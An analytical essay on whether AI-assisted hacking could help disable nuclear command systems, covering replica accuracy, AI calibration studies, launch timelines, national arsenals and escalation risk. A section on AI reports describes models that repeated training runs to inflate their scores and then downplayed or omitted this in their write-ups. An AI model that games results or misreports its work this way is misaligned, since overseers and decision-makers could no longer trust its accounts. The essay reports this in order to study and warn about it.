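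The makers of Stuxnet reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's. AI has begun to do some of the work of building simulations. *DED-Agent* (2026) describes AI agents that turn a written request into a simulation of heat in laser-based metal printing, run it, and correct it against measurements. The agents produced complete specifications in all five test cases. But when one request left out several settings, they had to assume values for them, and the error was about 13%. Someone simulating a secret radio network would have to assume much more, and could not correct the simulation by measuring how the real network behaves under attack.

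Repeating a test reduces the role of luck, but it does not correct a mistake that every trial shares. Suppose there is some chance that the attacker's replica is accurate in every way that matters, and that if it isn't, the plan still has a 20% chance of working on the real system. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Chance that the replica is right | Overall chance if the plan works on 90% of replica trials | Overall chance if the plan works on every replica trial |
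|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 80% | 76% | 84% |
| 95% | 87% | 96% |
| 99% | 89% | 99% |

Thousands of trials can improve the attacker's odds by moving it from the middle column to the right-hand one, but to move down the table it needs better knowledge of the target. For a 99% chance of success overall, the attacker would have to be almost 99% sure that the replica was right.

Finding several routes helps in the same limited way. Three independent routes that each work 70% of the time would give a 97% chance that at least one works. If all three depend on the same map of the network, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, and all fail when it is, that chance drops to 78%.

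Building many different replicas is better because it protects against uncertainties that the attacker knows about. If spies cannot tell which of four software versions a command post uses, the agents can test attacks on all four. They cannot test attacks on a backup radio that none of the stolen documents mentions, because every replica will lack it. Some important parts of the system may never be visible in peacetime, such as equipment that the rival keeps switched off until a war starts.

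The rival can also introduce errors deliberately. Lalwani cited an argument by Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND study on AI and nuclear war, that states could use AI to improve military deception. The argument was about offsetting better surveillance, but it also applies to hacking. If the rival planted false network plans where spies would find them, the attacker's agents would build a replica that matched the plans but not the real system.

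### Whether AI could notice that the replica was wrong

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether AI agents can tell from experimental results that a model is missing something, as a good scientist sometimes can. The agents had to work out a material's thermal properties using a simulator, the results of one heating experiment, and up to four more experiments of their own design. For each property, they had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks, the researchers had secretly left real physics out of the simulator, for instance by having it treat a plate with a glued joint as one solid piece. The "real" sample was itself a more detailed simulation, so the researchers knew the right answers exactly.

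In one example, the flawed simulator fitted the data almost perfectly but gave a conductivity 12% too low. When the simulator lacked some of the physics, seven of the nine models gave ranges that contained the true value only 20% to 62% of the time. The figure was 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. Asking models for wider ranges did not help. Most models could pick the right simulator from a menu but failed to notice when every simulator on the menu was wrong, although only three tasks tested this. An attacker with hundreds of different replicas would be relying on its agents to notice if every replica was wrong.

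The two best models' success is the most encouraging evidence for the attacker. These models did well partly by designing experiments in which the flaw hardly mattered, such as heating the sample gently. A cyber attacker can do something similar by quietly watching the real network and comparing it with the replica. But the attacker can watch only the parts of the network it has reached, each observation risks discovery, and gentle probing will not show how the system and its crews behave when someone tries to shut the system down.

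In every task with missing physics, the current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra correctly predicted the result of a more extreme experiment, within their stated ranges. Their simulators were wrong about the material but still good enough to make the predictions an attacker wants. I expect this to work less well for a command system. Heat flows through a plate in much the same way at higher power, but a military unit that loses contact may switch to a method the attacker has never seen it use.

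### What an AI system would report

A leader would hear about all this from his staff, who might hear about it from the AI system that did the work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, give a reason to be cautious about such a system's account. They asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training AI models and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Neither model's method came close to matching a recent human invention that the models had not seen. When they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Their records show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out.

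An agent that did this with a cyber attack could badly mislead its owner. If an attack works half the time, an agent that tries it five times has a 97% chance of at least one success to report, but the leader gets only one attempt, with a 50% chance of success.

Owen and Bye caught the problem by checking the models' work, and a government could do the same after a rehearsal, but not in the minutes before a missile launch. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of working and the agent always reports success when the attack works. If the agent also reports success after half of its failures, a report of success raises the leader's confidence only from 70% to 82%. For the report to raise it to 99%, the agent could falsely report success after no more than about 2% of failures.

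Nobody has published such a rate for attacks on military networks, and the nearest measurements are of other tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its highest effort setting, and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer to a factual question. It does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong, and an agent that can inspect a machine has more to go on than one answering from memory. But GPT-6 Astra did well on the heating tasks, so a family of models can be well calibrated on one kind of problem and guess often on another. An attacker would need to measure its agents' honesty on the task itself, and for a nuclear command system it would again have only replicas to test them on.

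Better models may not solve the problem. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) argues that AI will make leaders overconfident in a crisis, so that they overestimate how vulnerable an enemy's systems are to a first strike. He adds that the sophistication that reduces a system's routine errors may also make its misleading outputs more convincing. His argument is not based on an experiment, but *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, similarly concludes that the greater danger from cyber exploits is that overconfidence in them encourages more aggressive attacks on nuclear forces. Wargame players have no real cities to lose, so real leaders might be more careful.

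### A briefing that sounds too sure

An official might tell a leader that the AI system silenced the rival's command system in all 3,000 trials, that five separate AI reviews put the chance of success above 99%, and that there is no sign the rival has noticed anything. All of this could be true, and it could still be wrong to conclude that the attack would work.

The 3,000 trials took place on replicas, so the official is assuming, without saying so, that the results also hold for the target. If the five reviews used the same model and the same stolen files, they are closer to one independent opinion than to five. The attacker would also see no sign of discovery if the rival had found the foothold and decided to watch it.

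The leader may learn as much from what the official leaves out as from what the official says. The official should tell the leader how many plans failed before this one succeeded, which features of the rival's system the analysts had to guess, and what the submarine commanders would do if they heard nothing. The leader should also be suspicious of a precise percentage based on thin intelligence.

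People are prone to accept such a briefing even without AI. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists four biases that affect leaders' decisions: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a plan will take and what could go wrong), the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement because the evidence fits together neatly) and the prominence effect (letting the most important-seeming goal crowd out the others). It notes that authoritarian leaders have more freedom to act on these biases. Thousands of consistent trials would especially strengthen the illusion of validity, since results from the same replica naturally agree with each other.

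Asking for more detail might not help. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots. A short list of assumptions would be more useful than many more pages of results. The agents in *DED-Agent* flag every value they assume, so the user can see which ones affect the prediction most. An official who flagged assumptions for a leader in the same way would have to say how sure the analysts were that the replica matched the real system. If they were 80% sure, the official should tell the leader 84%, based on the illustrative figures in the replica table.

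## What a cyber attack would add to a physical strike

A cyber attack that could not disable a command system might still slow it down while missiles destroyed the weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking "potentially buys time in coordination with everything else you have to do". Hackers would have to achieve much less in this case, because the effect has to last only until the warheads land. How much the delay would help depends on which weapons the attacker wants to destroy.

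### Minutes for silos, weeks for submarines

A missile in a silo is at a fixed location that the attacker knows, so it probably survives only if it is launched before a warhead arrives. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that each step between the first warning and the launch must wait for the previous one, so slowing any step delays the launch.

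The US Defense Department reports that China's satellites can get a warning to a command centre within three to four minutes, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Suppose a warning takes four minutes to reach the leaders, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes another five. Pimpale treats five minutes as an optimistic time for the leaders' decision. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whose work he draws on, thought Russian leaders would need at least 15. The table shows what a ten-minute cyber delay would do under these illustrative assumptions.

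| Attacker's flight time | Leaders' decision time | Launch without hacking | Launch with a ten-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 16 minutes to spare | 6 minutes to spare |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 6 minutes to spare | 4 minutes too late |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 minutes too late | 14 minutes too late |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 14 minutes too late | 24 minutes too late |

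The delay changes the outcome in only one of the four cases. The ten-minute flights are realistic, because a submarine near the coast can fire missiles on a low path that reach targets 3,000 kilometres inland in about that time. An attacker with enough of these missiles would not need hackers to hit the silos before they could launch. Pimpale says hacking is the most direct way for AI research to affect launch on warning, but he also ranks defeating launch on warning as the part of a disarming strike that depends least on AI.

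Hacking would be more useful in a mixed attack. Lieber and Press imagined American submarines, bombers and cruise missiles hitting Russian silos first, with American land-based missiles following a few minutes later. A cyber attack that delayed Russia's launch could keep the surviving missiles in their silos until the second wave arrived.

The table also assumes that the target intends to launch before the first detonation. A 1981 US directive set a policy of not relying on this, and in 1997 a National Security Council official said the United States would confirm actual detonations before retaliating. Pimpale suspects that other nuclear powers would probably wait for at least one detonation too. If leaders plan to wait anyway, an attacker gains little by delaying their first warning.

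The delays may also overlap, so the attacker could gain less time than their sum. Pimpale guesses that killing the target's leaders would cause a delay of about ten minutes while authority passed to someone else, and he adds this to the delays from hacking and jamming. But if technicians take eight minutes to restore a warning display while a new commander takes ten to assume authority, the attacker gains ten minutes, not 18. Pimpale notes that the commander could use the wait to study the attack and choose a response. He also thinks it would be hard to stop orders from reaching the silos, especially if the state had buried plenty of spare cables.

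Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where a surprise attack could destroy them along with the silos. Once the launchers have dispersed, the attacker needs hours to find them. Pimpale thinks the launchers might receive no orders for a few hours if the attacker destroyed the communications satellites and used nuclear explosions to black out long-range radio. That might give drones time to arrive and search, though physical attacks would cause most of the delay.

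Pimpale concludes that an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines at sea, since few kinds of radio signal penetrate seawater. But the delay would do little for the attacker unless it could find the submarines in the meantime. Suppose that eight are at sea and that each hour of searching gives a 1% chance of finding any particular one. After a day the attacker would have a 21% chance of having found a given submarine, but less than one chance in 200,000 of having found all eight. After a week its chance of having found all eight would still be only about 20%. By then the crews would have noticed the silence, and some might have acted on orders they already carried.

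### What a lead in AI might make possible

In his June 2026 article, Pimpale argues that a country with a large lead in AI could endanger its rivals' deterrents by the mid-2030s. Hacking is a small part of this argument. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack warning systems outright, but says AI's skill at finding flaws, which Mythos Preview demonstrated, could help an attacker confuse or delay these systems, or make leaders trust them less.

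He expects AI to matter more by making military hardware cheap. The attacker could then afford radar satellites to spot launchers and submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He thinks such systems have been physically possible but too expensive so far, and that AI could cut their cost tenfold if it did most of the engineers' work.

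Satellites, drones and missile interceptors would also make delaying launches with a cyber attack more valuable. The attacker could use the extra time to find launchers with satellites and drones, and interceptors could stop some of the missiles that were still launched, so the hackers would not have to delay every launch.

The forecast of falling costs is the weakest part of the argument. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, which makes missile defence uneconomical. He then supposes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

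Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. The direct cost of what they sell makes up 31% to 51% of their spending, and the rest goes to research, development and administration. If AI did all of that other work for free, total costs would fall only to about a third to a half of their current level. A tenfold cut would also require production to become roughly 70% to 80% cheaper. Pimpale expects savings there, because production also employs engineers and uses components whose price mostly reflects research and testing. But he calls mass production his largest technical uncertainty, since much of the necessary knowledge has never been written down.

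The attacker would also have to keep its AI lead long enough to build all this. Pimpale estimates that building it would take two to five years after a country gained a sufficient lead, and he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have equally capable AI before most of the satellites were in orbit. He thinks one country will probably pull further ahead, because governments will guard their research more closely and better AI will speed up the development of its successors, but nobody knows whether that will happen.

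His forecast for software may be too cautious. He expected AI to complete tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, but METR's lower estimate of the task length GPT-5.6 Sol can handle is already about 11 hours. Faster software development would help the hackers directly, but it would help less with the satellites because people still have to build and launch them.

### Cheap countermeasures and perfect timing

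Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a threatened state does not need AI as good as its rival's to protect its nuclear forces. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Each of these makes the attacker less sure that it has found every real launcher and submarine.

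Pimpale agrees that nets and decoys would work against radar satellites and that a state could deploy them within months. But he argues that the attacker could then use lasers to detect exhaust fumes, pushing the defender towards sealed tunnels and other expensive shelters. He thinks the side with better AI would win this contest because it could adapt faster. That is plausible for design work, but a state can put up a net much faster than its rival can launch a new constellation of satellites.

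The sceptics' other main argument is that every part of the strike has to work at the same time. Timing is especially difficult for a cyber delay, which warns the target if it starts too early and achieves nothing if it starts after the target has launched its missiles. Pimpale calls coordination "by far the biggest uncertainty" in defeating launch on warning. An attacker would have to spend months preparing its submarines, bombers, missiles and hackers without a leak. He thinks AI could help with the planning, but thousands of people would still have to keep the secret and do their jobs on time.

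The sceptics also rely on a forecast that threatened states will notice the danger and respond in time, but states have sometimes been slow to do so. Winter-Levy said that from the 1960s to the 1980s the Soviet Union was late to adapt its submarines, and the US Navy became better at tracking them than most people realise, though never good enough for a disarming strike. He also cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years. Lalwani acknowledged that extremely rapid AI progress "could really change the calculus".

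The two sides give very different cost estimates for missile defence. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could make it possible to put 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. The systems differ, but most of the gap comes from Pimpale's assumption about how much AI will cut costs.

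### When the hackers give the attack away

Pimpale says that cyber attack is the part of defeating launch on warning that is hardest to guarantee. He adds that a target that detected a probe might raise its alert level. It would then send its launchers out of their garrisons and its submarines to sea. A failed hack could therefore leave the attacker worse off than no hack at all.

Suppose a strike without hacking has a 60% chance of disarming the target. A cyber attack that successfully delayed the target's response would raise this to 80%, but one that alerted the target would cut it to 10%. Hacking therefore raises the chance by 20 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 50 when it alerts the target, so it helps the attacker only if it is more than two and a half times as likely to work as to alert the target. With a 70% chance of working, a 20% chance of alerting the target and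 a 10% chance of doing neither, hacking would raise the overall chance of success from 60% to 64%. If the chance of alerting the target were 30%, hacking would lower the overall chance to 59%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a cyber attack that usually works can still make a strike less likely to succeed.

Most of the danger to the attacker comes from preparing the cyber attack. If the cyber attack begins after the missiles have launched, its failure gives the target little information beyond what its satellites have already detected. But the attacker usually has to break into the target's systems beforehand, and the target may discover the intrusion. If the attacker's leader learns of the discovery, he can call off the strike. He is in much more danger if the target keeps the discovery secret and prepares for an attack.

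The best time for the strike also differs from the time when a leader might want it. Pimpale considers an attack out of the blue the most feasible kind, because most of the target's weapons are then in known places. But in a crisis, when a leader might settle for less than near-certainty of success, the target would probably send out its launchers and submarines before the hackers did anything.

### Three kinds of target

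Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had the following forces in January 2026. Warheads count as deployed if they are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Warheads in military stockpile | Deployed warheads | Submarines for nuclear missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 |
| China | 620 | 34 (uncertain) | 6 |
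| France | 290 | 280 | 4 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4 |
| India | 190 | 12 (uncertain) | 4, of which 3 may be operational |
| Pakistan | 170 | None | None |
| Israel | 90 | None | 5 (possibly nuclear-armed) |
| North Korea | 60 | None | None with operational missiles |

The claim is weakest against a large force with submarines at sea, such as the American one. The United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, and about 970 warheads on submarines. Even if a cyber delay worked perfectly and the attacker destroyed every silo, it would have destroyed fewer than a quarter of the deployed warheads. Winter-Levy's figure of 200 warheads on one submarine is a maximum, but SIPRI's estimates still imply a typical load of 80 to 100.

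The attacker might also face retaliation from America's allies. Britain keeps one submarine at sea with about 40 warheads, and a delay in American networks would not affect it. A cyber delay would be less useful against Britain than against China, even though Britain's arsenal is about a third the size, because Britain's deterrent does not depend on launching within minutes.

The claim is stronger against a force that relies on silos and mobile launchers. Russia also has submarines, but *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 324 intercontinental missiles on land, with 198 on mobile launchers and 126 in silos. A delay of a few minutes could determine whether the missiles in silos, and any mobile missiles still in their garrisons, escaped destruction.

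The attacker would still need enough warheads to destroy its targets. Lieber and Press calculated in 2006 that destroying Russia's nuclear forces on land would take 2,890 warheads, over a thousand more than the United States now deploys. Russia's forces have changed since then. More accurate missiles would reduce the number needed, but a delay caused by a cyber attack would not.

China depends even more on its land-based missiles, and its nuclear force is changing quickly. According to SIPRI, it has 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, about 340 of them silos and most of the rest on trucks. China currently appears to store most of its warheads away from its missiles. It could not retaliate within 30 minutes with a missile that has no warhead, even if its warning system worked, so a short delay caused by hacking would add little to a surprise attack.

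That may not last. According to the US Defense Department, China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos and is building the sensors it would need to launch on warning. There is no public evidence that those missiles carry nuclear warheads. If China arms them and relies on launching them before they are hit, a delay of a few minutes could defeat that deterrent. Its submarines would limit the damage, since they seem to be on patrol almost continuously and each can carry 12 missiles.

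The case for a cyber-enabled disarming strike is strongest against a small arsenal with few command links, and North Korea's is the closest example. North Korea has no operational submarine missiles, so the attacker would not have to search the ocean. It also has no known early-warning satellites, which makes a surprise attack easier. Little is public about its command system, but a small force under one leader probably has fewer ways to send an order than the American force does. Hackers might therefore be able to delay launches by most of the force at once, and a delay of several hours would give the attacker time to look for mobile launchers.

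A small arsenal would also leave fewer missiles for the attacker's defences to stop. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If their misses were independent, they would almost certainly stop three surviving missiles with one warhead each. They would have about an even chance of stopping all 12 missiles from a Chinese submarine, and practically no chance of stopping all of the roughly 64 warheads that a Russian submarine would typically carry. The real odds are probably worse, because a good decoy could fool every interceptor in the same way.

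A disarming strike would be difficult even against North Korea, which has more than 150 short- and medium-range launchers that might carry its 60 or so warheads. The attacker would not know which launchers were carrying them. A single warhead on Seoul or Tokyo could make the strike a disaster, and the 44 interceptors would not help there because they are designed to protect the United States. North Korea's command system is poorly connected, which gives hackers less to attack, and its forces may have arrangements to launch without an order. A strike looks more feasible against North Korea mainly because the United States already has far more warheads than North Korea has launchers, an advantage that does not depend on AI or hacking.

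## How fear of the capability shortens the target's decisions

A government that thinks hackers could disable its nuclear forces may prepare to launch them more quickly, whether or not any rival could do it. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that this danger depends on whether the potential target believes a disarming strike might work. He was writing before AI models could carry out whole attacks on networks. Since then, AI test results have given governments new reasons to believe such a strike might work.

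### Guessing at a rival's secret tools

AISI reported publicly that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy in every run it completed, so foreign defence ministries could read the result. They would reasonably assume that a rival's intelligence agencies have tools at least as good, since an agency could take the same model, remove its safeguards and train it on secret material. Governments outside the group that first received Mythos Preview had a similar problem in April, because they knew the model existed but could not examine it.

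The limits of these tests are little comfort to a target. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so an attacker can't be sure of getting the same result against a guarded network, but the target still has to worry about that possibility.

The target could try to settle the matter by searching its own networks. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that a rival has a foothold in its command system, and thinks a search would find a foothold 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, its estimate falls to about 2%. But if the target believes that the rival's AI agents hide so well that a search would find them only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers its estimate only to about 18%. (These numbers, like the others in this section's examples, are invented.) The search and its result are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how well the target believes the rival can hide.

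Acton describes an extreme case in which a state learns of a cyber attack only when it tries to launch its weapons and cannot. A state that takes this possibility seriously could rationally suspect an attack without having seen any sign of one. A false warning of incoming missiles is at least disproved when no missiles arrive, although the minutes before that are dangerous.

Governments probably differ in how seriously they take this threat. Acton quotes two Chinese scholars who found their colleagues acutely aware that hackers might get into China's nuclear command system. Russian experts disagreed. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, thought the command systems were too isolated and well protected to be vulnerable, while another called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among the new non-nuclear threats. All these opinions date from 2016 and 2017,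 so they don't cover AI.

### Spying that looks like sabotage

A target that finds an intruder has to work out why the intruder is there. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* explains why even states that don't want war break into each other's networks. The book adapts the older idea of the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe.

Attackers have to prepare their access in advance, so a state that only wants the option of attacking has to break in during peacetime. States also break in to defend themselves. According to Buchanan, documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA broke into computers that Chinese operators used to launch intrusions, and learned about the operators' past victims, future targets and tools. The state that discovers such an intrusion still cannot safely ignore it, because an intruder who came to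 gather information may have all the access needed to delete files.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, which Buchanan wrote with the political scientist Fiona Cunningham, examines this problem in a crisis between the United States and China. Both sides would search their networks harder once a crisis began, so they would be more likely to find an intruder at the worst time, even one that had been there for years. The intruder's government might promise that it was only spying, but this would offer little reassurance, because an intruder can switch from spying to attack without any visible sign. Some evidence suggests that the hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began by spying.

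Buchanan and Cunningham think leaders might respond to an intrusion with force because they fear losing the use of their own forces, or because the crisis has already convinced them that the rival is hostile. Emotion could make them more or less willing to take that risk, since angry people tend to accept risk and frightened people tend to avoid it. The specialists who would recognise the intrusion as routine may also be absent when leaders decide.

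Even proof that an intruder is only spying might not reassure the target. Acton points out that a state that camouflages its missile launchers cannot know whether the camouflage worked unless someone attacks them. But a state that finds a spy in its command network knows that some of its defences failed, and the spy may have been collecting the launchers' locations.

The target may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. A White House official recalled that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. Parts of the government were already preparing a response when investigators traced the intrusion to a group of teenagers in several countries.

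Entanglement creates another way to misread an attack. American early-warning satellites can detect a nuclear attack, but they also help defend Europe against conventional missiles. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton explains that Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles through, but "from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war." His earlier article, *Escalation through Entanglement*, calls this "misinterpreted warning". It can happen even when the target does not fear being disarmed. The United States is fairly confident that its forces would survive, but its 2018 nuclear policy explicitly left open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its command system.

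Hacking makes such mistakes more likely because code can spread further than intended. A program meant for a conventional air-defence network might reach a nuclear one, especially since every nuclear state except Britain has aircraft, missiles or other systems that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons.

Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) notes that hackers and nuclear planners rarely work together, so the hackers may not realise how their actions would look to the other side's nuclear commanders. The article summarises four years of joint work by American and Chinese researchers, who concluded that the two countries could reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

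### How belief changes the meaning of a fault

An ordinary equipment failure can make a frightened government suspect an intrusion, even if it finds no intruder. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how people can draw different conclusions from the same failure. It compares how likely the evidence would be if an explanation were true with how likely it would be if the explanation were false.

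In a tense period, leaders might see a 1% chance that a rival has begun an attack, while there is a 2% chance that part of the command system will fail for reasons unrelated to an attack. Out of 10,000 such periods, 100 would involve an attack and 9,900 would not. Such failures would cause an outage in 198 of the 9,900.

If the leaders think that an attack would cause this kind of outage only 5% of the time, they should expect 5 outages from the 100 attacks. That makes 203 outages altogether, of which 5 come from attacks, so an outage implies a 2.5% chance of attack. If they think that an attack would cause the outage 50% of the time, they should expect 50 outages from attacks out of a total of 248. The same fault now implies a 20% chance of attack. In general, if A is the chance of attack before the fault, F the chance of an innocent fault and E the chance that an attack would cause the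 fault, then

Chance of attack after the fault = (A × E) / (A × E + (1 − A) × F)

The two calculations differ only in what the leaders believe the rival's hackers can do, a belief they may have changed after reading about an AI test. The equipment and the rival's intentions are the same in both. The table shows how much the result also depends on how dangerous the situation already seemed.

| Chance of attack before the fault | Chance after it, if an attack would cause the fault 5% of the time | Chance after it, if an attack would cause the fault 50% of the time |
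|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 22% | 74% |

In the earlier example of Ellsberg's critical risk, a state with an even chance of disarming its rival would prefer to strike once it saw more than a 15% chance of being attacked. An outage that implies a 2.5% chance of attack would leave the state far below that threshold, while one that implies 20% would put it above.

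A state that fears for its own command system will seldom have a good chance of disarming its rival. Acton thinks it would be more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the rival into backing down or, in less extreme cases, to make nuclear threats or disperse its mobile launchers.

Belief in the rival's skill has a limited effect by itself. Even if leaders were certain that an attack would cause the outage, seeing the outage would raise their estimate of the chance of attack from 1% to only 34%. It would go much higher only in a crisis or with more evidence. But frightened people may also misjudge the evidence. Acton notes that operators may be tempted to blame hackers for a breakdown if their superiors would otherwise hold them responsible for it.

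### Fifty missiles in Wyoming

Just before two in the morning on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles. VICE's *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong* quotes a lieutenant telling a support centre by phone that they had "no idea what's happening right now". Isolating the fault took about 45 minutes.

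Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, later wrote in the Gulf News article *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked* that officials had thought hackers might be responsible for the failure. The real cause was a badly fitted circuit card. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

According to Blair, the crews could not have fired the missiles if the president had ordered it. The Air Force said the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected". Both statements could be true because, as Arms Control Wonk (2010) explained, an aircraft could still have controlled the missiles when the crews on the ground could not.

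An innocent explanation was likely because the United States was not in a nuclear crisis and similar faults had occurred at two other missile bases in the late 1990s. Without a crisis, before the fault the chance of an attack was probably well below the 0.1% in the table's top row. If leaders learn that innocent outages are more common than they thought, an outage should worry them less. In the 1% example, raising the chance of an innocent fault from 2% to 4% would cut the implied chance of attack from 20% to 11%.

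The Air Force could also check for signs of an attack. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, reports that the backup systems were working and that security forces used cameras to survey all 50 launch sites. Suppose the backups would appear to work after 95% of accidental faults but during only 20% of attacks, because a competent attacker would try to disable them too. Seeing that they appeared to work would then cut the implied chance of attack from 20% to 5%.

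How much the check reassures leaders also depends on what they believe about the rival. If they think AI-assisted hackers could make dead backups look healthy, so that the backups would appear to work during 80% of attacks, the check lowers the estimated chance of an attack only from 20% to 18%. Believing that the rival's hackers are highly capable makes the fault more alarming and the follow-up check less useful.

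Inspecting the sites in person took several hours. That delay was acceptable on a quiet Saturday, but in a crisis leaders might have to act before the inspectors reported. If they had put the chance of an attack at 10% before the fault, and thought that an attack would cause such a fault half the time, their estimate would rise to 74% before they had any inspection results, as the table shows.

### Why waiting starts to look dangerous

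Leaders who fear losing contact with their forces want to give the launch order before that happens. In the previous section's timetable, a 30-minute missile flight leaves them at most 21 minutes to decide. If they think hackers could delay the order by ten minutes, they have to decide within 11. If they also suspect that the warning will come five minutes late, they have only six. Because they plan for both delays, they lose those 15 minutes even if no hacker could cause either delay.

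When a missile from a submarine near the coast would arrive in ten minutes, leaders already have at most one minute to decide. They can hardly shorten that, so they may look for arrangements that need no decision at the time.

A threatened government could respond by raising the alert level of its forces, planning to launch on warning instead of absorbing an attack, or removing steps from its launch procedure. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) expect that states which fear AI-assisted attacks on their command systems may want fewer steps between a warning and a launch. These states might also give mobile launcher crews more authority, so that the crews depend less on radio messages from headquarters. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think states could make these changes even if they overestimate AI. They think the risk of an accidental launch would be greatest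 in countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan.

Acton describes two such changes. A state might remove the electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent unauthorised use of some nuclear weapons, because it fears that hackers could jam them shut. It might also authorise commanders in advance to launch if they lose contact with the national leadership, a step called predelegation. To avoid relying on hackable communications at all, it would have to trust with that authority the fairly large number of junior officers who can pass on a launch order without electronics.

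Predelegation makes an ordinary communications fault much more dangerous. A crew that loses its link to headquarters normally waits, but under some forms of predelegation the loss could be one of the conditions for launching. Acton cites Ellsberg's account of officers who, while the United States still delegated launch authority, tended to regard a loss of communications as an attack.

If the target disperses its launchers, the rival may take this as preparation for an attack and raise its estimate of being attacked from 5% to 20%. By the earlier calculation, it would then prefer to strike if its chance of success were at least 33%, down from 83%. Dispersal also makes the target harder to disarm, which should discourage the rival, unless it has already concluded that war is coming and that it will soon lose its foothold in the command system.

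### Evidence of restraint

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, the best experimental test of this mechanism, found that fear made players more cautious about using nuclear weapons but less careful about controlling them. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equal rival, and the dispute became an invasion in the second scenario. The designers randomly told teams that they had an exploit that could cut off the rival's nuclear launches, that they had a vulnerability because the rival had such an exploit against them, both, or neither. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of the teams with only an exploit used them, as did 11% of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. None of the teams with only a vulnerability did,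 and many of their players said that doubts about their own command system had restrained them. But some vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or automated it. The game took about three hours and no opponent responded to the teams' moves, so it could not test how leaders would behave once a rival had reacted to their precautions.

Real cyber attacks have rarely led to escalation. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews studies of past cyber attacks, hacking during conventional wars, wargames and public opinion, and none found that cyber operations are associated with more violent crises. The damage is usually limited and temporary, and people seem to react to it less emotionally than to bombs. In one survey that *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* cites, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

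Leaders may also have good reasons not to fight even when they take an intrusion seriously. Buchanan and Cunningham suggest that the dispute may not be worth a war, that the state may expect to lose, or that it may worry about punishing the wrong adversary.

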